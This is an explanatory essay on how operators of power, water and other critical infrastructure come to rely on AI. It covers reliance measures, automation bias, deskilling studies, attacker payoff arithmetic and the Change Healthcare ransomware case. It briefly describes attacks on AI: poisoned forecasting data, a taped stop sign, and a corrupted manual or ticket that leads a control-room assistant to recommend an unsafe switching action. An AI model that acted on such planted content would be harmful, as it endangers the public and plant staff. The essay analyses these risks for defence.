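# Reliance on AI in critical infrastructure: attacker incentives, the harm from attacks, and how AI components can be secured

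## Critical infrastructure and the AI systems in it

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose loss would seriously damage public safety, health, the economy or national security. It includes power grids, water supplies, hospitals, railways, telephone networks and banks. Computers have long monitored and controlled much of this infrastructure, and operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software that forecasts demand, spots failing equipment, advises staff and sometimes adjusts a process directly. Where such software works well, people organise their work around it. This raises two separate security questions, whether dependence on AI gives attackers more reason to attack and whether it makes a successful attack more damaging.

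Congress defined critical infrastructure in law in October 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. A system in any industry can qualify if its loss would do this much harm, and the word "virtual" means that software can qualify too.

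The test has proved hard to apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) recounts how a national database at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. The 2001 wording remains law, but agencies have since moved part of their effort from guarding listed assets to keeping functions going, so that the loss of any one component matters less. The newer approach suits AI better, because a forecasting model has little value as an object and matters for what stops or goes wrong without it.

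Much of the physical work in these systems depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, unlike the office IT that handles email and billing. OT includes industrial control systems, fire controls and electronic building locks. An error in OT can injure people or wreck equipment. For that reason, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates infrastructure protection, and eight partner agencies from seven countries wrote separate guidance on AI in OT, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

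### From the sensor to the business network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. CISA and its partners use it to show where AI already sits or could sit:

- Level 0, field devices: the sensors that measure a process and the actuators, such as valves and motors, that move it. Their readings supply the data from which developers train predictive models.
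- Level 1, local controllers: small industrial computers, such as programmable logic controllers, that regulate one process automatically. Some modern ones run a compact, ready-trained model that flags abnormal readings on the spot.
- Level 2, local supervision: the control-room screens and the supervisory software behind them (SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition). A model here can pick out early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator.
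- Level 3, site-wide supervision: systems that cover a whole site, among them the historian, a database of past readings. Models use the historian's records to predict when equipment will need maintenance.
- Levels 4 and 5, the enterprise and business networks: the IT behind corporate processes and decisions. Language models and AI agents can streamline work here, for instance where engineering and business tasks meet.

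In a hypothetical waterworks, a sensor reports the water level in a storage tank, and a controller starts a pump when the water level falls. The control room displays the water level and the pump's status, the historian stores both, and the business network uses the stored data to plan electricity purchases. An AI system at any level reads data that originated at Level 0, so a false measurement there can reach every level above.

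People also have more time to catch an AI system's mistake when the system is further from the machinery. A planner has to read a maintenance forecast at Level 3 before it has any effect, whereas a wrong output inside a controller takes effect at once. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The levels are also less separate than the list suggests, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Such a connection links equipment near the physical process to a supplier outside the plant.

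### Prediction, language and action

In older automation, an engineer writes the rules, such as starting a pump when a tank falls below a set level. CISA and its partners focus instead on software that learns its behaviour from data, and they distinguish machine learning in general from two newer forms of it, large language models and AI agents. The differences can be seen in their guidance's fictional example of a utility that wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails.

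A predictive model takes in sensor readings and maintenance records and returns a single number or label, such as the probability that a generator will fail within the month. It can go wrong by missing a failure or raising a false alarm.

A large language model takes in text and produces text. In the same plant, it might use the warning and a 400-page manual to write instructions for the repair crew. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. It can also hallucinate, which means it produces a plausible falsehood. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

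An AI agent carries out steps towards a goal. After a generator warning, for example, it might check the parts store, order a bearing and book a shutdown. A person normally decides whether to act on the output of a predictive model or a language model, but an agent acts without that check unless the operator insists on approving each step. For security purposes, any of these systems, together with its data and supporting software, counts as an AI component once it is part of an infrastructure system.

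Prediction is the oldest and most common use. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. The uses it reports include no explicit example in OT of generative AI, which includes language models. That finding is two years old, and the paper's sources often left unclear which type of AI an operator meant. CISA's later guidance still placed language models typically at Levels 4 and 5, though they might work on data exported from the OT network. Operators may have installed any of these systems without depending heavily on them.

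### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI, and plain failures

DHS guidelines from April 2024 separate three dangers that news reports and policy papers often group together as "AI risk to infrastructure". The Industrial Cyber article *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists them as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. A waterworks that uses a predictive model to forecast the next day's demand for water could face all three.

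A criminal who uses a language model to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password is carrying out an attack using AI. This attack can succeed even if the waterworks uses no AI itself. DHS also counted automated physical attacks as attacks using AI, according to *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. If the criminal instead corrupts the data that goes into the waterworks' forecasting model, the AI is the target. If the model's forecast is too low in a heatwave because its training data included only mild summers, the AI has failed without an attacker.

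The categories can overlap, since an attacker can use AI to attack AI. Others define the categories differently. Crichton and colleagues use two, one for malicious use and one for all vulnerabilities and failures of deployed systems, so a forecast that an attacker has poisoned falls in the same category as one that is merely bad. The Department of Energy used four categories, including a separate one for compromise of the AI supply chain, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*, a news article on the federal assessments.

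The DHS division is the most useful for studying attackers' incentives because it separates accidents from deliberate attacks, which can look identical to operators. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect her. He observes that an attack on the system would have looked exactly the same. Such accidents are therefore good evidence of how much harm a wrong output can do, but not evidence that anyone would cause that harm deliberately.

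### Integrity and availability

Security engineers sort attacks by the property of a system that the attacker destroys. An availability attack makes a system stop working. An integrity attack leaves it running but makes its data or outputs wrong. (A third property, confidentiality, concerns theft of information. It matters here mostly because a stolen model or dataset makes other attacks on AI easier.)

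Suppose that an attacker shuts down the waterworks' forecasting server one evening. The staff notice the blank screen and set the pumps by last week's schedule. That schedule is the fallback, the manual or conventional automatic method used when the AI component cannot be, and the harm from the attack depends largely on how well the fallback works. Now suppose that the attacker leaves the server running and lowers every forecast by a fifth. The screen looks normal, so the staff have no reason to switch to the fallback, even though it would work. The pumps fill the tank only to the level the lowered forecast requires, and by breakfast the pressure in the upper districts has dropped.

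An attack that corrupts an AI system's output can also cause a loss of availability. Comiter describes attackers who make a security system mistake stray cats and blowing trees for intruders until its owners, tired of false alarms, switch it off.

### The argument for special protection

With these terms in place, the case for treating AI in infrastructure as a security problem of its own can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

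1. Operators come to rely on AI for functions that are costly to lose.
2. That reliance raises what an attacker gains.
3. Attacking the AI is cheap enough to be worth it, compared with the other routes open to the attacker.
4. A successful attack does more harm than it would have done without the reliance.

Therefore AI components need protection beyond that of ordinary software.

Comiter made an early policy argument that reliance on AI gives attackers more to gain. He named five areas of immediate concern: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that AI is taking over, and civil society. He called them attractive targets that were growing more vulnerable as they adopted AI for critical tasks. He was most explicit about the filters that keep terrorist propaganda off social networks. Because these filters had become the first and in many respects the only line of defence,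 he expected "strong incentives" to attack them and to build tools that make such attacks easier.

His opening example of a low-cost attack is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a self-driving car's software mistakes for a green light. He prices the tape at $1.50. To the objection that attacks on AI demand rare skill, he replies that deepfakes, or synthetic videos, came out of advanced research, but amateurs were soon making them at home with an app. This shows at most that attackers could attack AI. The third premise also depends on whether they would prefer doing so to using a stolen password.

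Comiter's clearest example of greater harm also involves driving. Human drivers manage fairly well at a broken traffic light, but a driverless car would run a stop sign that vandalism had made unrecognisable to it, and its passengers would have no chance to intervene. This trivial vandalism becomes dangerous because the car has no human driver, who would still have recognised the sign. Comiter adds that where many applications share one model, a successful attack compromises all of them.

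Comiter argues that AI systems need more than ordinary security because their weakness is of a different kind. A conventional vulnerability generally comes from a programmer's or user's mistake, which somebody can find and correct. Attacks on AI exploit the way models learn, so even a model trained carefully on clean data remains open to them. He still sees a role for conventional defences, since many attacks on AI begin with the ordinary theft or alteration of a dataset or model, and CISA likewise holds that access control, auditing and encryption still apply. But he also wants operators to limit how much depends on AI. Before building a system, they would weigh its value, how easily it could be attacked, the damage an attack would do, the consequences of going without it, and the alternatives, and they might decide not to use AI at all.

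Comiter's five areas do not include power or water, and his examples are mostly image classifiers from before operators had language models or agents to consider. Applying his argument to a power grid or a waterworks extends it, so each premise needs evidence from those settings.

The premises also support different parts of the conclusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The attacker's gain and the ease of the attack affect the probability, while the added harm makes the consequences worse. The harm can increase even if the probability does not. For example, attackers might never target a waterworks' forecasting model because using a stolen password is always easier. But if the staff no longer knew how to set the pumps themselves, any breach that happened to take the model down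 would still do more harm. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first round of government assessments and found that guidance from the Department of Homeland Security had not led agencies to fully measure either the probability of attacks or the harm they could do.

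## What it means to rely on an AI system

An operator can use an AI system without relying on it. For example, a waterworks that buys a demand forecast nobody reads loses nothing if the software becomes unavailable. Reliance is the degree to which a function fails or degrades when its AI component is absent or wrong, and the effects of absence and error need to be assessed separately. In the earlier waterworks example, the staff could manage without their forecast, but they had no reason to stop using it when it was a fifth too low.

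Psychologists use "reliance" differently, to mean something a person does. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, describes the common view that reliance follows from trust in the system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes reliance from trust, and treats relying too little and relying too much as opposite failures. An infrastructure function, however, can depend on AI whether or not its staff trust it. If a control room has cut its night shift from four people to one and counts on software to watch the alarms, it relies on that software even if the remaining operator distrusts every alert.

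### Four measures of reliance

Four facts about an AI component give a fair idea of how heavily a function relies on it:

- Authority: whether the AI only advises, acts once a person approves, or acts alone.
- Time to harm: how long the function can go without the AI before people or equipment suffer.
- Time to fallback: how long the manual or conventional method takes to start.
- Ability to run the fallback: whether enough people on shift still know how to do it.

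How long a service can run without its AI system matters mostly in comparison with how long staff need to take over. Suppose an AI runs a town's water pumps, the tank holds six hours of water, and staff need 40 minutes to take control of the pumps. Losing the AI then causes some inconvenience. If a heatwave leaves only 30 minutes of water in the tank, the town has no water for ten minutes. If the only two people who could set the pumps by hand have retired, the takeover may not happen at all, even if there is a written procedure for it.

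When the AI is wrong, staff start the takeover only after they notice the error. If the tank holds six hours of water and they find the error after five and a half, they have 30 minutes to complete a takeover that takes 40. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems when an AI's outputs become unsafe or too inaccurate. Such a threshold helps only if somebody is checking the outputs against another source.

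### A forecaster, a detector and a hidden model

A grid operator might predict the next day's electricity demand with a machine-learning model while keeping its older statistical model running. People approve the schedule based on the forecast. If the new model fails, today's schedule is already set, and the older model can immediately produce the forecast for tomorrow's. Staff can also tell that a forecast may be wrong when the two models disagree widely. The operator therefore relies little on the new model, but its reliance can grow without any change to the software. If accurate forecasts lead it to keep less spare generation on standby or stop maintaining the old model, the same failure will do more harm.

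Reliance on an AI intrusion detector, which watches a computer network for signs of an attacker, is harder to judge. Infrastructure operators have long relied on commercial tools of this kind, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Crichton and colleagues' paper. If the detector stops, the pumps keep running. Harm begins only if an intruder is present, so it could start within minutes or never, and the operator can no longer tell which. People can start reading the security logs straight away, but they may get through only a small part of what the software covered. If the detector keeps running but misses an intrusion, its screen looks the same as when there is no intrusion.

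Sometimes an operator does not know that it has an AI component. CISA and its partners point out that suppliers increasingly build models into their devices, such as models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. Suppose that a controller with a hidden model loses the internet connection that the model needs and begins to regulate a pump badly. Staff check the pump, the sensor and the wiring. They have no procedure for running the controller without its model, because nobody knew it had one. Nor has the operator measured how much the plant relies on the model. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components and whatever depends on them, and to get details of embedded AI from suppliers.

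### Advice that nobody checks

A language-model assistant in a control room could lead an operator to take an unsafe action, even though it only offers text and so appears to have the least authority of any AI component. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator is short of time, tired of alerts and working with incomplete information, and may well accept the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure.

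The assistant's real authority depends on how often people check its advice. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, c the share that staff check against an independent source, and d the share of errors that such a check catches. If staff pick recommendations to check at random, and act on everything they have not found to be wrong, the expected number of wrong actions is

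N × e × (1 − c × d).

In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 1% are wrong, and staff catch 90% of the errors in those they check. If they check every recommendation, about one wrong action gets through each month. If they check one in twenty and approve the rest unchecked, between nine and ten get through, compared with ten for an agent authorised to act alone. With so few checks, the assistant has almost as much power as the agent, even though a person still formally makes every decision.

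The rate at which staff accept an AI system's advice does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Accepting 99% of recommendations is excellent judgement if the rejected 1% are the wrong ones. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct acceptance rate and often judge overreliance by whether the advice was right. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is not a check on its advice. CISA and its partners suggest comparing AI outputs with other sensors, voltage readings or what workers can see and hear.

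### What adoption surveys measure

Surveys of AI adoption mostly count how many organisations use AI. Detailed recent surveys in finance show how large the gap can be between that number and the number of organisations that have handed over control to AI.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK financial firms, published their fourth AI survey on 26 October 2026. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, according to the article, and the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made.

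*Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. If that percentage also refers to the 105 firms, it is about two firms. Fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments in current or planned deployments.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, seems to contradict this. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of autonomy. An agent that can open a support ticket unprompted has some autonomy, but a bank would probably not consider it broad.

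The widest survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), with responses from 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions: 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI suppliers and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, but only 40% had reached the two most advanced stages. Four of the five most common uses were in the back office, led by process automation at 79%. The figures for individual uses include pilots, which a firm can usually end without disturbing its customers.

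None of those percentages measures what would happen if the AI were taken away. The closest evidence is in the UK survey, where firms rated many of their cloud providers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested their plans for leaving, according to Lewis Silkin. This is evidence of reliance because it concerns whether firms have a workable fallback. The lack of testing also seems to fall short of the FCA's expectation that firms stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand any dependence on a single model, as reported in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

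The evidence on energy and water covers how AI is used more than how much. CISA and its partners list applications from fault detection to maintenance planning, and Thapa and colleagues observe that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than methods of assuring their safety are maturing. This doesn't establish how a plant would fare without its AI. A utility that uses every application on the list could still manage by hand for a week, while another with a single model could be in trouble within an hour. The evidence is better in health care, where researchers have measured how well doctors work when the AI is off.

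### Unapproved use by staff

Organisations can report only the AI they know about. Thapa and colleagues call it "shadow AI" when staff use AI without approval or documentation, and therefore without a risk assessment, a security review or logs. For example, an infrastructure engineer might ask a public chatbot to diagnose a fault, write code or analyse an incident.

Such use can create reliance that no manager has chosen. A maintenance team might quietly use a chatbot to interpret fault codes for a year, while the official inventory lists no AI in the process and nobody plans a fallback. If the company then blocks the website, repairs would slow down and managers would struggle to see why. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, investigators would have no log that leads back to it. Team members may also paste in network diagrams or equipment lists, which CISA and its partners class as highly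 valuable to attackers and of lasting use to them. Surveys answered by management probably understate the practice, because staff have an obvious reason not to report it.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias. In aviation and monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to miss problems that an automated system did not flag and to follow its bad advice. That evidence concerns conventional automation, though the report also cites studies of AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

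Effort seems to affect whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from an AI if the correction took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Control-room staff face similar extra work when they must open three other screens to check a recommendation.

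Infrastructure operators differ from the participants in many experiments on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. On this evidence, an experienced grid operator should be harder to mislead than an online worker.

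An emergency could reduce some of that advantage. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites research linking greater overreliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations. The second finding complicates the advice of CISA and its partners, who recommend that operators ask for explanations so that staff can validate an AI's outputs. A detailed explanation may help staff detect a wrong recommendation, or it may make them more likely to believe it.

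Experiments that directly test automation bias in control-room staff are hard to find. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* is close to one, since it compares a language-model assistant with an ordinary dashboard in industrial tasks. But it records participants' stated willingness to rely on each system in future, which may not match what they would do if given a wrong answer during a night shift. For now, the argument that automation bias affects control rooms rests largely on analogy with aviation, medicine and laboratory studies.

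### Loss of skill

Unlike automation bias, which causes harm while the AI is running, loss of skill matters once the AI is unavailable and staff have to do the work themselves. CISA and its partners warn that OT staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, but the best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera.

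*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The clinics then switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

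Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

With the software on, the rate was 25.3%. This was higher than the 22.4% rate for unaided examinations in the same months, but no better than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. If the fall in unaided performance is real, a comparison made only after adoption overstates the AI's benefit. An infrastructure operator has the same problem, and needs to measure its manual performance before introducing AI.

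The study is stronger evidence that the detection rate fell than that AI caused the fall. It was retrospective, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. The largest falls occurred at the two clinics with the highest starting rates, where some decline towards the average would be unsurprising. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

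A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between the first and last phases disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

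Pedersen and colleagues planned their comparison in advance, so their study has the stronger design, but it does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Its adjusted estimates are imprecise, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Based on the two studies, skill loss among doctors is possible but unproven.

Control room operators may be more likely than doctors to lose skills by relying on AI. Polyp-detection software only marks a spot on a screen, and the doctor still steers the camera and examines the bowel. A plant operator whose AI sets the pumps could go months without setting them by hand. Colonoscopy studies can't show how much operators' skills decline, but a utility can measure this by timing its staff in regular manual takeovers, which would also keep them in practice.

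## What attackers gain when operators depend on AI

The second premise in the case for special protection is that reliance on AI raises what an attacker gains. To test it, it helps to write out the attacker's decision as a sum. The attacker's payoff is

pG − C − E

where p is the probability that the attack succeeds, G is the gain if it does, C is the cost of carrying it out, and E is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of being caught multiplied by how much that would hurt. For a criminal all of these can be in dollars. For a government or a terrorist group, a dollar figure for G is only a rough stand-in for political value.

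Attackers have limited time and people, so an attack is worthwhile only if its payoff is positive and higher than that of anything else they could do. A crew that expects to make $50,000 from a month's work on a waterworks will attack a law firm instead if the same work there would bring in $200,000.

### An extortion example

Suppose that a power utility loses $2 million for every day that its scheduling AI is down, until staff get the fallback running. A criminal who disables the AI can extract a quarter of the total loss as a ransom. The attack has a one in ten chance of success, costs $100,000 and carries an expected penalty of $20,000. (These figures are invented.)

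If the fallback takes one day to start, the total loss is $2 million and the ransom is $500,000. The payoff is

0.1 × $500,000 − $100,000 − $20,000 = −$70,000

and the criminal has no reason to attack. Now suppose that the utility stops practising manual scheduling, and its fallback comes to take ten days. The total loss rises to $20 million, the ransom to $5 million, and the payoff to

0.1 × $5,000,000 − $100,000 − $20,000 = +$380,000.

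The utility became a profitable target only because it would now take longer to recover; its software is no easier to break into than before. With these numbers, the attacker breaks even at a delay of 2.4 days.

Better security can cancel the effect. If the utility cuts the chance of success to 2% but still needs ten days to recover, the criminal's payoff falls to −$20,000. The margin is small, since a twelve-day recovery would bring the criminal back to breaking even.

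The example assumes that the criminal knows how long the outage would last, but real attackers have to guess. They may guess higher if a utility boasts of having replaced its night shift with software. A fast fallback that outsiders don't know about won't deter anyone, although it will spare the utility from having to pay. The ransom is also limited by how many days of outage payment would avoid. If engineers can restore the AI from a clean copy by the next morning, the ransom stays small even if nobody remembers how to schedule by hand.

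### The ransom at Change Healthcare

In February 2024, criminals extorted Change Healthcare, a service that many organisations depended on. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The attack is evidence about dependence on one service rather than about AI.

Change, a clearinghouse owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims from hospitals and doctors to insurers, checks patients' eligibility and supports pharmacies. It processed 15 billion transactions a year, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey* (2024). Fortune (2024) put its share of US medical claims at between a third and a half, worth $1.5 trillion a year, though InsuranceNewsNet found estimates of the share as low as 15%.

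UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, blamed the attack on a server that lacked multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. He also confirmed that the company had paid a $22 million ransom to a gang called BlackCat, according to The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*. The company believed the intruders had been inside for nine days before they released the ransomware, HealthLeaders reported.

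Hospitals and doctors bore much of the damage. They lost an estimated $100 million a day early on, according to Marketplace's *February cyberattack causes chronic pain for health care industry* (2024). SecurityInfoWatch's *Kodiak* (2024) reported a higher figure from a company that tracks claims data, $2 billion a week in hospitals' cash flow. Much of this money was probably only delayed. At 476 hospitals that received federal relief, Medicare revenue fell sharply until the end of March, then rose above the previous year's level in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*. Even so, McDill (2025), in *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program*, describes a cash-flow crisis that threatened hospitals' ability to make payroll, and relief that missed hundreds of rural and unaffiliated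 hospitals.

The American Hospital Association surveyed hospitals from 9 to 12 March, and about 1,000 responded. Of these, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% a direct impact on patient care. These percentages may be too high for hospitals in general, because the hospitals that suffered most had the most reason to reply. Switching to another clearinghouse was difficult or very difficult for 67%, and 81% said their workarounds had been only somewhat successful, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*.

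The $22 million ransom was large, but far less than a quarter of the harm. IBM's *Change Healthcare attack expected to exceed USD 1 billion in costs* reports that UnitedHealth's finance chief expected direct costs of $1 billion to $1.15 billion for the year, so the ransom was about 2% of the company's direct costs. The comparison is rough, because UnitedHealth bore those costs even though it paid. Still, the ransom was less than a quarter of what hospitals and doctors were losing each day. It was probably small partly because they weren't the ones negotiating. An extortionist can charge only for harm that the payer feels, so a criminal may earn little from attacking a service relative to its importance to the country.

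The attackers had also stolen personal data on more than 190 million people, and UnitedHealth might have paid something to protect it even without an outage, so the ransom was not purely a price for ending the outage. If part of the ransom was for the data, UnitedHealth got little for it. NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack* reports that the data was never deleted. BlackCat kept the whole payment and disappeared, so G was zero for its affiliate, the partner behind the break-in. A second gang then tried to extort more money and failed.

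The case partly supports the second premise. Criminals collected a very large ransom from a service with few substitutes, but they may have chosen Change only because they found an unprotected server. Bloomberg's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024) reports that some lawmakers at the Senate hearing asked whether UnitedHealth's reach had concentrated risk that criminals exploited. The hospitals would have been harmed just as much if an AI system had been processing the claims, because they had nowhere else to send them. AI would make that problem worse only if it caused the alternatives to decline.

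### What other attackers want

Criminals can also make money from a wrong output. Suppose a grid operator buys the next day's electricity according to an AI forecast, and a trader secretly causes the forecast to be too high. The operator buys more than it needs, the price rises, and the trader profits by selling electricity bought earlier at a lower price. An outage of the forecasting system would spoil this scheme, because the operator would switch to its fallback. The trader's gain depends on how closely purchases follow the forecast and on whether anyone compares it with a second one. But the expected penalty could be high, because the trader's profit would appear in trading records.

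A government at peace may gain most by breaking into a rival's systems and waiting. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of a crisis in which being able to shut a rival's port would be worth $200 million. Access to the port's systems is then worth $10 million today, if the access lasts until the crisis. Using it early would lose most of this value, because the port would probably find the intruder and close the route. If the port can no longer move containers without its scheduling AI, a shutdown lasts longer and the access is worth more.

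Some groups seem to be preparing in this way, although not specifically against AI. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* describes a 2026 report by Dragos, a company that sells OT security. Dragos found that several groups with different geopolitical alignments had moved from looking around OT networks to mapping control loops, the cycles of measurement and adjustment that keep a physical process steady, and learning how to disrupt them. Dragos inferred from this that the teams "are being told to prepare to act", but a government might also want the same maps purely to make a credible threat.

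Coercion of this kind can succeed without an attack. A government might warn a neighbour that the neighbour's water plants will fail if it joins a war. The longer the plants would take to recover, the more the neighbour has to lose by joining. But the warning gives the neighbour a reason to hunt for the intruder and practise running the plants by hand, so the threat may not work again.

Hacktivists, who attack to publicise a cause, care more about whether a failure is visible than how long it lasts. A ten-minute power cut during a televised football match might serve them better than ten days of slightly worse maintenance schedules. Some of their best targets may be systems that little depends on. For example, a water company's customer chatbot could make headlines if it began insulting people, even if the water supply was unaffected.

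For terrorists, the harm itself is the gain. If reliance on AI makes an attack more deadly, G rises even though nobody pays them. Punishment means little to someone who is prepared to die, so E is close to zero, and the main obstacles are the cost and difficulty of the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar distinction for advanced AI. It proposes deterring powerful states with the threat of sabotage, but keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists altogether.

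An insider, such as an engineer who has a grudge or has been bribed, already has access, which makes C low and p high. An insider may also know that a documented fallback does not exist in practice, which outsiders would have to guess. The penalty is the main deterrent because investigators would have few suspects, but it deters less if the sabotage can pass for an ordinary fault.

### Retaliation and public anger

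Many attackers who could cause physical damage seem to choose not to. TechTarget reports that Waterfall Security Solutions, another security company, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the magazine that organised criminals typically have little interest in causing physical harm, because they want money and hurting innocent people is bad for business. Governments probably hold back too, according to the magazine, because a country they attacked could respond in kind.

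A state that blacks out a rival's cities faces an enormous E in the formula. A gang that kills hospital patients attracts more police attention, and it may lose the public tolerance that Harrington thinks some hackers enjoy when they attack a large company. Because a longer or deadlier outage provokes a stronger response, greater reliance on AI might raise the penalty for attackers as well as the gain.

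However, the low number of attacks is weak evidence that attackers are holding back, because it would also be low if they wanted to cause damage but found it too difficult. The Change Healthcare attack suggests that restraint offers limited protection, since a gang can harm patients without intending to. BlackCat attacked a payments company, and three-quarters of the responding hospitals reported effects on care. Concern for reputation also restrains only groups that plan to stay in business, and BlackCat cheated its own partner as it shut down.

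Attackers have less reason to fear retaliation if the victim can't tell who attacked, or whether there was an attack at all. Attacks on AI could reduce that fear because, as Comiter observed, they can look exactly like accidents. If a grid's forecasts drift for a month before a blackout, engineers may spend weeks arguing over whether the model was just bad. An attacker who expects that argument will consider retaliation less likely. The threat of retaliation also deters much less in a war, when the two sides are already doing each other as much damage as they can. Access that attackers gained earlier and kept in reserve is most valuable then.

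Restraint also matters less if more people can attack. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that generative AI can analyze publicly available technical drawings and process manuals, so that hacktivists "or anyone determined enough" could learn how a plant's control loops work. This would lower C for people with no country to protect or business to run, though she gives no figures for how much C has fallen.

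### When a product becomes common enough to attack

If reliance attracts attackers, attacks should increase as a technology spreads. In the 2000s, criminals infected huge numbers of Windows PCs but mostly ignored Apple's Macs. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008), the best-known attempt to predict such an increase, used game theory to estimate when criminals would start targeting Macs widely.

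The model fits on one line. Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs, and v the value to a criminal of each computer infected. O'Donnell assumed that every other computer ran antivirus software that stopped 80% of new malware, and that no Mac ran any. Attacking the others would then yield (1 − 0.8)fv, and attacking Macs (1 − f)v. The two are equal when

0.2f = 1 − f, so f = 5/6.

Macs would become the better target once they made up more than a sixth of all computers, or about 16.7%.

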